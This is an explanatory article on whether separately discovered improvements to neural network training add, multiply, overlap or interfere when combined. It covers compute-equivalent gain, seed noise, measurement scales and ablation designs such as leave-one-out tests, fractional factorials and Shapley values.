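# Do separately discovered improvements to deep learning training add up when combined?

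## What a training improvement is and how its gain is measured

Deep learning means training neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, until they do some task well. Researchers publish many changes to the training process, such as a new kind of layer, a new rule for updating the network, or a better way to choose the data. A typical paper tests one change against one existing setup and reports a gain. People who build models want to use many of these changes at once, but the separate papers don't show how large the combined gain would be.

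Stanford DAWN's 2018 *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* describes two published techniques that speed up training on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. Minimal-effort backpropagation, which skips most of the correction signal at each step, gives a 3.1x speedup, and storing numbers in only 8 bits gives 3x. If the factors multiply, using both gives a 9.3x speedup. The same speedup would cut training from 60 minutes to 7 for an already fast method on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. The DAWNBench team, which runs a public benchmark of training speed, knew of no way to test this except slow experiments. The techniques it did combine fell well short of the speedup that multiplication predicts.

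When Kimi (2026), a Chinese AI developer, announced its K3 model in July, it credited changes to architecture, training and data with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the earlier K2. The announcement gives one figure for all the changes combined.

### What happens in training

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable values in the layers are called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The architecture is the arrangement of the layers. Training searches for good parameter values by running a loop. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2023) breaks this loop down roughly as follows.

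1. The computer loads a batch of examples from the training data.
2. The network computes its outputs, and a loss function condenses their errors into one number, the loss. For a language model this is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment (the "token") that actually came next.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient: for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little.
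4. The optimizer uses the gradient to change every parameter.

The simplest optimizer subtracts a multiple of the gradient g from each parameter w:

w_new = w − η·g

Here η is the learning rate, the size of the step. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, uses a more elaborate rule:

w_new = w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

In this rule, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every parameter toward zero. It is a form of regularization, a technique that keeps a network from fitting its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

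These choices and their numerical settings together make up a recipe. Researchers have found improvements in every part of it. In a standard language model's architecture, each layer adds its output to a running sum in which all layers count equally. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each layer weight the earlier outputs, using learned weights that depend on the input. Among optimizers, Muon works on whole matrices of parameters, while AdamW treats every number separately. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares Muon and other methods with AdamW.

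Some improvements take very little work, such as changing how the learning rate falls during training. Many developers lower it to a tenth of its peak. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) instead lowered it linearly to zero. Their 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss after 80 training tokens per parameter than it did after 200 with the usual schedule, using 60% less compute.

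Stochastic depth, a regularization method, skips randomly chosen layers during training. The results in its original paper imply a speedup of about 1.25x on a 110-layer image classifier at unchanged accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization changes the training objective to favor parameter values around which the loss stays flat. Mixed-precision training stores some of the parameters and intermediate results in a shorter number format, so each step takes less time. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped or cropped photographs.

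### Three ways to measure a gain

The most familiar way to measure a training improvement is to train the network with and without the change and compare accuracy on a fixed benchmark. The difference in scores is easy to understand, but scores alone don't show how gains on different benchmarks compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) ask, for example, how ten percent more accuracy on a mathematics test compares with ten percent more on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

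Language-model researchers often compare the loss at a fixed amount of compute, the total number of elementary arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, introduces a public platform that compares architectures at five compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs, using the same training data and the same held-out text for measuring loss. Loss responds to small improvements that a benchmark would miss, but it is further from what users care about. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) gives the example of Mamba, an architecture that often reaches a lower loss early in training but does poorly on complex reasoning.

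A third approach fixes the result and measures the time or computation needed to reach it. DAWNBench timed entrants until their networks reached 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 93% of images. It was designed this way because larger batches or less precise numbers let the machine process more examples per second but can leave the network short of the desired accuracy. According to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), the best times fell from under 30 minutes to under 3, and the industry benchmark MLPerf adopted the same measure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) counted operations instead of minutes, and found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute seven years later.

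Running time can rise even when the operation count falls. This happened when Bartoldson and colleagues split the layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, into smaller factors, because the machine spent its time moving data in and out of memory. A claim such as "1.4 times faster" is therefore incomplete without details of the measurement. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) defines speedup as the resource the baseline needs to reach a target divided by the resource the new method needs. It lists what else the reader must know: whether the resource is tokens, steps, operations or seconds, what the target is, and whether anyone tuned the baseline.

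### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues used training compute as a common unit for gains measured on different tests. They measure how well a model with a training budget C performs with a given change, then estimate the budget C′ that a model without the change would need to perform equally well. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. They devised this measure for techniques applied to finished models, but it works just as well for changes to training.

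Suppose a baseline recipe reaches a loss of 3.00 with 10^20 FLOPs, and a change to the recipe lowers the loss to 2.95 with the same budget. The baseline alone would need 1.67 × 10^20 FLOPs to reach 2.95, so the change has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.67, even though it lowered the loss by less than 2%.

Such large factors come out of small loss differences because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A usual description of the curve is L(C) = E + A·C^(−β), where E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. Setting the baseline's loss at the larger budget equal to the improved loss and solving for the ratio gives

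gain = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/β)

The invented case has E = 2 and β = 0.1, so the gain is (1.00/0.95)^10, or 1.67. A small β gives a large exponent, which magnifies any error in the measured losses as well as the improvement.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) measures the gain from one architecture change in two ways, reporting a training loss 2.7% lower at its largest scale and an average compute speedup of 1.58x at equal loss. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), which tests a different architecture change, fits curves to models of 70 to 626 million parameters and estimates that the baseline needs 1.30 times as many FLOPs as the modified model to reach a loss of 3.00. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed the components of a small language model one at a time, and most of the gains were below 2x.

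The measured gain can depend on the size of the training run and on the task. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute, f(C), because the same change can be worth more or less in a larger run. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup of Muon and similar optimizers over AdamW fell from 1.4x at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion, measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss. Davidson and colleagues add that a fivefold gain on one benchmark is less useful than five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help on many tasks, while a given technique may help on only a few.

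### Seeds and noise

Training is partly random because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order. A number called the random seed determines both, and changing only the seed gives a slightly different network with a slightly different score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a run to measuring an object twice to learn how precise the ruler is, and acknowledges that its own project had been reporting differences smaller than its measurements could resolve.

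Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard observes that the field treats gaps of this size as significant enough to justify publication at selective venues. Most pairs of runs differ by much less than the full range. The standard deviation was 0.23 points, so the typical error in comparing two single runs is about 0.33 points. Choosing the best of many variations can cause a larger error. If a researcher tries twenty variations that have no effect and keeps the best, its score will on average be about 0.4 points too high, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Picard thinks that many published results are overstated for this reason, though he does not doubt that the methods work.

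Seeds are also only part of the noise. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks in vision, language and biology. Drawing a different sample of the data changed scores the most. The starting parameters usually contributed less than half as much variance, and the search for good settings contributed about as much as the starting parameters. The total variation was about as large as the individual improvements between successive record scores on such tasks.

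How much language model results vary between runs depends on the measure. Allen-Zhu found that changing the seed alone can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% for models of 1.3 billion parameters, so a reported gain of 2% at that size may be due to chance. Loss varies much less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation between runs of about 0.008 for a model of 300 million parameters on a small dataset. Some gains are much larger than the variation between runs. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) repeated its runs with three seeds, and the improvement from its copying component was 15 to 40 times the standard deviation.

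### Why researchers test changes one at a time

The cleanest way to credit a gain to a change is to add the change to a starting recipe, called the baseline, and hold everything else fixed. An ablation instead removes or reverts part of a finished recipe to see what that part contributed. Limited compute also favors testing changes one at a time. Ten changes allow 1,024 combinations, and Bouthillier and colleagues note that most researchers have the resources for only a handful of training runs. Wang and colleagues describe academic work on architectures as mostly small comparisons at a single point, against baselines that differ from paper to paper. Companies have the compute for more runs, but they rarely publish which ideas they dropped.

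Researchers who propose a new method also choose its baseline, and they have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Wen and colleagues took an AdamW recipe that several optimizer papers had used as their baseline and tuned only its learning rate. This gave a speedup of up to 2x on a model with 100 million parameters, as large as the speedups claimed for many of the new optimizers. None of the alternatives was more than 1.4x faster than a well-tuned AdamW. Comparing optimizers at identical settings is also unfair, because each needs its own tuning. For example, Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore measures how difficult optimizers are to tune, by running 100 settings of each of four optimizers and reporting the median speedup and how often a setting fails.

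Results for Attention Residuals show how much a measured gain can vary between baselines. Chen and colleagues found a consistent improvement across model sizes. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, which proposes a competing method, measured a 1.35x compute speedup from Attention Residuals. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), which also proposes a competitor, found the method slightly worse than the plain baseline at 0.5 billion parameters and also worse at 8 billion. The deficit on the smaller model is about 0.005 in loss. This is within the seed noise in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, but more than twice the noise in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, which works out to about 0.002. Only repeated runs of that 0.5-billion-parameter setup could show whether the deficit is real.

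Measuring two changes separately doesn't determine their combined speedup, even if both measurements are accurate. Suppose the changes speed up training by 3.1x and 3x on their own. Together they might give the full 9.3x. They might give only 5x, perhaps because both save the same wasted work. They might give 2x, which is worse than either alone, so the builder should drop one. Or they might give 12x, if one change removes an obstacle that had limited the other.

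## What it means for gains to add, multiply, saturate or interfere

To find out how changes A and B combine, a researcher needs four scores: the baseline with neither change, the recipe with A alone, the recipe with B alone, and the recipe with both. If f is the score, the interaction is

interaction = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), an introduction for epidemiologists and other applied researchers, derives this formula by subtracting the separate effects of two factors from their combined effect. The result also equals the gain from adding A to a recipe that already includes B, minus the gain from adding A to the baseline. The formula assumes that higher scores are better, so the signs must be reversed for loss.

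Suppose the baseline scores 60 on some benchmark, A alone raises this to 64, and B alone raises it to 63.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60 | 63 |
| With A | 64 | ? |

The separate gains are 4 and 3 points, so the missing score would be 67 if they simply added. Other values are possible:

| Score with both | Interaction | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | +3 | Complementarity |
| 67 | 0 | Independence |
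| 65 | −2 | Overlap |
| 62 | −5 | Interference |

When the gains overlap, the combination still beats either change alone, so a builder who has the resources for both should keep both. When they interfere, the builder should keep A and drop B, even though B improved the baseline on its own. The combination in this example still beats the baseline by 2 points, so comparing it only with the baseline would miss the interference.

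Interactions are harder to measure than gains because they combine the errors of four scores instead of two. With the seed noise that Picard measured and one run per cell, the typical error would be 0.46 points for an interaction and 0.33 for a simple gain. An interaction of half a point, which is larger than many published gains, could easily be noise.

### The answer depends on the scale

If one change has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 and another has a gain of 3 whatever else is in the recipe, the two together perform like a baseline run with six times the compute. Independent compute gains therefore multiply, and their logarithms add:

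log g(AB) = log g(A) + log g(B)

Here g is the compute-equivalent gain. The interaction on this scale is the left side minus the right side, and the baseline drops out because its gain is 1, and log 1 is zero. The DAWNBench team's example of 3.1x and 3x has no interaction if the combined speedup is 9.3x. Putting the raw factors into the first formula would give 9.3 − 3.1 − 3 + 1 = 4.2, which looks like strong complementarity. Independence still has to be tested. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, ran interaction experiments and then scaled down the product of their separate multipliers.

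Even the sign of an interaction can change with the scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* cites a study of smoking and asbestos in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is about 3 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects predicts, but only 0.78 times what multiplying the separate risk ratios predicts. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. According to the tutorial, any two factors that both have an effect must interact on at least one of these scales. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that two training improvements do or don't interact unless they know which scale was used.

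Benchmark accuracy adds a difficulty of its own, because it can't go above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale using an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. It is steepest at 50% and flattens toward both ends, so the same increase in capability raises the score less when the score is near 0% or 100%. On multiple-choice tests with four options, the lower end is about 25%, the score for random guessing.

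An invented example shows how this affects an interaction. Suppose that doubling training compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by 1.5. Changes A and B each have a compute-equivalent gain of 2, and together they have a gain of 4, so they are independent on the compute scale. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. Either change alone raises the odds to 6 to 1, and both together raise them to 9 to 1, or 90% accuracy. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger model.

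| Baseline | With A or B alone | With both | Interaction in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 20.0% | +1.4 points |
| 80% | 85.7% | 90.0% | −1.4 points |
| 96% | 97.3% | 98.2% | −0.4 points |

When measured by accuracy, the changes are complementary in the weak model and overlap in the stronger ones, but their effect measured by compute is the same in every row. A and B together add barely 2 points in the last row because the benchmark, not the recipe, has run out of room for improvement.

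Saturation can therefore mean that a score is nearing its ceiling, or that each further change is worth less because the recipe already has so many. Loss can also make gains look saturated when they aren't. In the loss curve from the previous section, with a floor of 2 and β = 0.1, a baseline at a loss of 3.00 falls by 0.067 when its compute doubles. Ten independent changes worth 2x each would multiply to a 1,024x gain, but they would lower the loss by only 0.50, compared with 0.67 if the separate reductions added. To show the recipe itself is saturating, a researcher would have to find that the compute multipliers shrink as changes accumulate.

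Which scale to use depends on the decision. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives the example of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, so a doctor with few doses should look at differences. A company deciding whether a product is accurate enough likewise cares about the final score. Someone asking how far better recipes can replace computing power needs compute multipliers. When the choice is unclear, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting the result on two or more scales. For scores with a floor and a ceiling, it uses the logarithm of the odds by default, which is also the scale on which the invented changes add exactly.

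### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Changing the scale of measurement removes some interactions but not others. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, gives the rule from measurement theory. On a plot, one line shows the scores without A and another shows the scores with A, each running from "without B" to "with B". If the lines don't cross, some transformation that preserves the order of the scores will remove the interaction. If they cross, the order reverses and no such transformation can remove it.

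Changing the scale can't remove interference. In the example above, B raises the baseline from 60 to 63 but lowers the recipe with A from 64 to 62, and stretching or squeezing the scale can't turn a fall into a rise. The same goes for a change that hurts the baseline but helps once another change is present. The overlap and the mild complementarity in the table, however, would both vanish on a suitable scale. A builder can therefore find out whether a combination beats the better of its two changes alone without choosing a scale. This argument covers only rescalings of a single measure, though, and loss and benchmark scores can rank two recipes differently, as they did for Mamba.

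Genetics gives an idea of how often the choice of scale matters. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effects of genetic scores on 32 traits differ between men and women. Of the 188 interactions it found on the usual scales, 23% lost statistical significance after a log transformation, and 46% lost it under at least one of the transformations tried. An apparent interaction for height vanished because the genetic effects are roughly proportional to height and men are taller on average. Most of the interactions for testosterone remained, as expected for a hormone whose biology differs between the sexes.

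### A hard case: better data and better models

An experiment by Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, shows how difficult these questions are in practice. They asked how much of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text, came from better text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public model recipe and one public collection of text, or corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the architecture, the optimizer and the settings. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

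Patel and Han trained one model on each combination of seven recipes and seven corpora, 49 in total, using one seed and 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs per model. They couldn't fairly compare losses because the models had learned from different text, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks of mostly multiple-choice questions. An additive model, which predicts each score from one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus, explained 88% of the variance in the scores. Patel and Han concluded that data and model improvements are mostly independent.

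Patel and Han also estimated compute multipliers at 10^19 FLOPs, their largest budget. They found 12.0x for six years of data improvements and 3.7x for six years of model improvements. If the gains are independent on the compute scale, the total should be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44x. But in a footnote, they give a joint gain of 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years. The two totals, both calculated from their figures, differ by a factor of about three.

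A 12x gain from new data, a 3.7x gain from a new recipe and a joint gain of 15x could mean either overlap or strong complementarity, depending on what was held fixed in each measurement. The post doesn't say which corpus was used to compare the recipes, or which recipe was used to compare the corpora. Overlap is the obvious explanation if the data gain was measured with the 2019 recipe and the recipe gain with the 2019 data. In that case, the new recipe adds only 15/12, or 1.25x, once the new data is in place. But if the gains were measured with the 2025 recipe and the 2025 data, then the new recipe alone gives 15/12, or 1.25x, and the new data alone gives 15/3.7, or about 4x. Those separate gains multiply to about 5x, so a combined gain of 15x would mean strong complementarity.

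The gap might also come from how the multipliers were calculated rather than from any interaction. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs. Its year-old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match that model, so the gain is about 3.3x. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at the previous year's budget of 10^25, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, a gain of 2.5x. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the algorithms at different levels of performance. If the joint rate and the separate multipliers in Patel and Han's post refer to different levels, the product of the multipliers need not equal the joint rate. A yearly rate from a trend line through all seven years could also differ from one calculated from 2019 and 2025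 alone.

The shape of the benchmark curve could also contribute. Small models often score only a little above chance, where each doubling of compute adds more points than the one before. If the gains from data and recipes add exactly in points on this part of the curve, their joint compute multiplier must be smaller than the product of the separate ones, as the figures suggest. Additive scores and a joint gain below 44x could then both be right. Patel and Han could settle much of this by publishing compute curves for all four combinations of old and new recipes with old and new data.

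### Why 88% is weaker evidence than it looks

The 88% figure describes the whole grid, so a large interaction could still exist in the corner that combines the newest recipe with the newest data. That corner matters most for whether improvements stack.

Take an invented grid without any noise. Number the recipes i = 0 to 6 and the corpora j = 0 to 6, from oldest to newest, and let the gain over the oldest pair be

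gain = i + 2j − ij/6

The newest recipe adds 6 points on the oldest corpus, and the newest corpus adds 12 points with the oldest recipe. Together they add 12 points rather than 18, so six years of work on recipes add nothing on the newest corpus. The interaction between the newest recipe and the newest corpus is therefore −6 points. The best additive model still explains 96% of the variance across the grid's 49 cells, because most of them lie far from that corner and the model adjusts its effects to fit them all.

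Geneticists have argued over the same mistake for decades. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, showed that an additive model often explains most of the variation in a trait even when the genes act only through interactions. This happens because the additive terms are fitted first, and only the variation they can't explain counts as interaction. When Huang and Mackay instead fitted interaction terms first, using randomly paired genetic variants, those terms explained most of the variation in simulated traits that were purely additive, and a substantial share of the variation in human height.

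The remaining 12% in the grid is also hard to interpret because, with one run per cell, researchers generally can't tell how much of it is interaction and how much is seed noise. They can test for an interaction of an assumed shape, such as one that grows with the product of the recipe effect and the data effect, but the test could miss an interaction of another shape. Repeating the four corner cells with several seeds would provide more information for little extra compute.

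### Tuning, benchmarks and scale

Data and recipes can interact because of a setting such as the learning rate, and retuning that setting would remove the interaction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a language model of 125 million parameters on the DCLM web corpus and on a version with more of the duplicate text removed. At one learning rate, the original corpus gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher one, the stricter version did better on both. No rescaling can remove an interaction that reverses the ranking, but developers normally adjust the learning rate for each dataset. If a yearly recipe keeps its own learning rate on every corpus, it may appear to suit some corpora partly because of that rate.

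The choice of benchmark also matters. Patel and Han acknowledge that testing capabilities gives noisier results than measuring loss, and they ran multiple seeds to tighten the bounds on their estimates. Their multipliers apply to ten mostly multiple-choice tests, and a corpus that helps a small model answer such questions might have a different compute-equivalent gain in programming or long reasoning.

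Their main reservation is that both gains may change with scale. They suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because these have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model can tolerate more of it, and filtering too strictly would mean training it on the same text many times, which tends to give worse results than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. The 12x gain from data might therefore shrink in larger runs. The 3.7x gain from models might understate what the newer recipes contribute, since much of the work on them went into keeping large runs stable and fitting them into memory. Such changes can make it possible to train with a compute budget at which the older recipe would have failed, but a comparison at 10^19 FLOPs shows little or none of that benefit.

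## Why different ablation designs give different answers

Two careful teams can study the same recipe and credit the same change with very different gains, because the gain from a change depends on what else is in the recipe. One team may have added the change to a plain baseline while the other removed it from a finished recipe. Both would probably call their experiment an ablation. The computer scientist Allen Newell introduced the term in 1975 by analogy with biology, and according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) it meant removing the parts of a system one by one. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) observes that deep learning researchers now use it for almost any experiment meant to demonstrate an improvement.

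Four designs are common. An add-one test compares the baseline with the baseline plus each single change. A ladder adds the changes one after another and credits each with the gain at its step. A leave-one-out test starts from the full recipe and removes one change at a time, putting it back before removing the next. A factorial design trains every combination.

| Design | Recipes to train for n changes | For 10 changes |
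|---|---|---|
| Add-one test | n + 1 | 11 |
| Ladder | n + 1 | 11 |
| Leave-one-out test | n + 1 | 11 |
| Factorial design | 2^n | 1,024 |

Repeating each recipe with several seeds multiplies the number of training runs. A leave-one-out test also needs a run of the plain baseline to measure the total gain.

### Two changes and their interaction

Suppose A alone improves the baseline by a, B alone improves it by b, and the interaction between them is e. The total gain from using both is then

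total = a + b + e

An add-one test measures a and b, which sum to a + b. A leave-one-out test compares the full recipe with the recipe that lacks one change:

gain credited to A = (a + b + e) − b = a + e

gain credited to B = (a + b + e) − a = b + e

leave-one-out sum = a + b + 2e

The interaction e appears twice in the leave-one-out sum because removing either change removes it. The leave-one-out sum is therefore below the total when the changes overlap (e is negative) and above it when they are complementary (e is positive). The add-one sum is off by the same amount in the opposite direction, so with two changes the total is halfway between the two sums.

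The first three rows below use the benchmark example from the previous section.

| Case | a | b | e | Total gain | Add-one sum | Leave-one-out sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Overlap | 4 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Complementarity | 4 | 3 | +3 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Duplicates | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Useless apart | 0 | 0 | +10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The last two rows are the extremes. If two changes do the same job, either one gives the full 4 points, so removing just one doesn't change the result, and a leave-one-out test measures no gain from either. If two changes only work together, an add-one test shows no gain from either, and a researcher who relied on it would discard both. A leave-one-out test would attribute all 10 points to each of them. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) discusses both cases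 for investment strategies, where managers want to know which feature of a strategy earned the return.

*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) may have found this kind of overlap in a factorial experiment on a system that looks up documents before answering questions. The experiment doesn't involve training, but the same arithmetic applies. One feature raised answer quality by 0.51 points without a second feature and by 0.27 with it. The second feature added 0.30 without the first and about 0.06 with it. The separate gains sum to 0.81 and the leave-one-out gains sum to 0.33, while the two features together added 0.57, halfway between those sums. The paper calls the overlap only suggestive, because it was the only one of eleven interactions distinguishable from noise and it shrank when other language models graded the answers. The paper reports the interaction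 as −0.12 rather than as e, which is −0.24, because the usual formula for factorial experiments halves it.

The same rule applies to the logarithms of compute multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9x, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7x. They found most of the separate gains by reverting single parts of a modern model, so the shortfall points to complementarity rather than overlap.

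With more than two changes, the leave-one-out sum counts each pairwise interaction twice and each three-way interaction three times. If all the interactions are pairwise, the total gain is still halfway between the two sums, and the difference between a change's add-one and leave-one-out gains equals the sum of its interactions with all the others. That difference can be zero even when the change interacts with others, because positive and negative interactions can cancel. Running both tests on ten changes takes 22 recipes, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination.

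Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, tested changes to the training of a small image classifier by adding each one to an early version of the recipe and removing it from the final version. Both tests counted the passes through the training data (epochs) needed to reach 94% accuracy. Adding identity initialization, which makes most layers initially pass their input through largely unchanged, cut training from 21 epochs to 18 in the early recipe. Removing it from the final recipe raised training from 9.9 epochs to 12.8, so it saved about 3 epochs in both tests. The two tests also roughly agreed for all but one of the other changes, which suggests that most of the changes are close to independent when measured in epochs saved. As a speedup, however, identity initialization is worth 1.17x in the early recipe and 1.29x in the final one, so it complements the other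 changes when gains are measured as ratios of compute.

### Ladders and the Shapley value

The gains in a ladder always add up to the total, which makes ladders popular for presenting a finished recipe. But the credit for each change depends on the order. In the overlap example, adding A first credits A with 4 points and B with 1, while adding B first credits B with 3 and A with 2. This happens because the whole interaction is counted in the gain of whichever change is added second.

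The first step in Jordan's ladder, setting the first layer's filters from statistics of the training images, cuts training from 45 epochs to 21. Five more changes bring it down to 9.9, so the first step gives a 2.1x speedup and the other five together give another 2.1x. Identity initialization saves about 3 epochs wherever it is added, so its speedup factor would be larger at the end of the ladder, where 3 epochs are a bigger share of the run.

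The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, removes the dependence on order by averaging each change's credit over all possible orders. For two changes it gives

credit for A = a + e/2

credit for B = b + e/2

In the overlap example, A receives 3 points and B receives 2. With more changes, the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the changes involved, as Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) explain in *HyperSHAP*, which applies the method to training settings. Moehle and colleagues recommend the Shapley value because it is the only rule with the four properties they want: the credits add up to the total, the baseline keeps its own score, identical changes receive equal credit, and a change never loses credit when its gains rise.

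The main drawback of the Shapley value is the number of training runs it requires. Ten changes can be added in 3,628,800 orders, which together cover all 1,024 combinations. A researcher can estimate the value from a random sample of orders, reusing the result for any combination that comes up twice, but each new combination still requires a full training run.

The Shapley value is also a poor guide to what to change next. It gives each of the duplicates 2 points, though removing one of them would make no difference, and 5 points to each of the changes that only help together, though adding just one gains nothing. It can also miss alternatives outside the two recipes it compares. In one example from *HyperSHAP*, Wever and colleagues compared a tuned language model recipe with its default settings, and most of the credit went to the learning rate. A wider analysis showed that tuning the optimizer's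 momentum instead could have given a similar improvement.

### Training only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of the possible combinations of improvements. It needs fewer training runs than a full factorial design, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing.

Suppose a researcher has three changes and trains four of the eight combinations: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three. The researcher estimates the average effect of A by comparing the two recipes that include it with the two that don't. Suppose also that A does nothing, and that B and C add 10 points together but nothing separately. The recipes with A gain 0 and 10 points, and the recipes without A both gain 0. The estimated effect of A is therefore 5 points, all of it due to B and C. For this reason, *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments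 using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) recommends this design only when interactions between pairs are negligible.

A larger selection of combinations can separate single effects from pairwise interactions, leaving them mixed only with interactions among three or more changes. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used such a design to test five changes to a small language model, training 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. The largest gains mostly added up. The exception was a gate on the output of the attention layers, the layers that let the model draw on earlier words. Adding the gate to the plain baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, but its average effect across the selected combinations was an increase of 0.002, which is within the noise.

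Sengupta points out that nobody trained the full recipe without the gate, so we can't conclude that it would do as well as the full recipe. The selection contains only recipes with one, three or five of the changes, so it includes no leave-one-out recipes.

The figures also suggest that interactions among three or more changes matter. Without them, Sengupta's estimates for the first seed would imply that adding the gate to the baseline raises the loss by about 0.001. The loss instead fell by 0.019, and the gap between the two figures is more than five times the standard deviation between runs. The comparison with the baseline used one seed and needs repeating, but it suggests that the design's averages may not match the effect of a change in a particular recipe.

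One remedy is to run a few extra combinations where they matter most. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested 8 of the 16 possible combinations of four components in a system that sets up simulations. The combination predicted to be best from those results was not among the 8, so the researchers ran it too.

### What a leave-one-out test can settle

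Someone with a finished recipe often wants to know whether each part is worth keeping. A leave-one-out test answers this directly by comparing the full recipe with the same recipe minus one part. The decision depends on the gain a + e, not on the gain a, which is measured on a baseline that nobody plans to use. The ablations of Rainbow, a game-playing agent that combines several published improvements, use this design.

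The result of removing one part holds only while the other parts stay in place. If removing either of two duplicates alone doesn't lower the score, the builder can drop either but not both. Changes that interfere with each other can mislead in a similar way. In the previous section's example, removing either change improves on the full recipe's score of 62, but removing both lowers it to 60. A builder who wants to simplify a recipe should therefore remove one part, then test the remaining parts again.

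Overlap among many parts can make every one of them look unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed individual units from a small trained network and found that removing a pair hurt performance more than the two single removals combined. These were parts of one network, not changes to training, but the result matches what the formula predicts for overlap. When e is negative, the loss from removing both, a + b + e, is larger than the sum of the two single losses, a + b + 2e.

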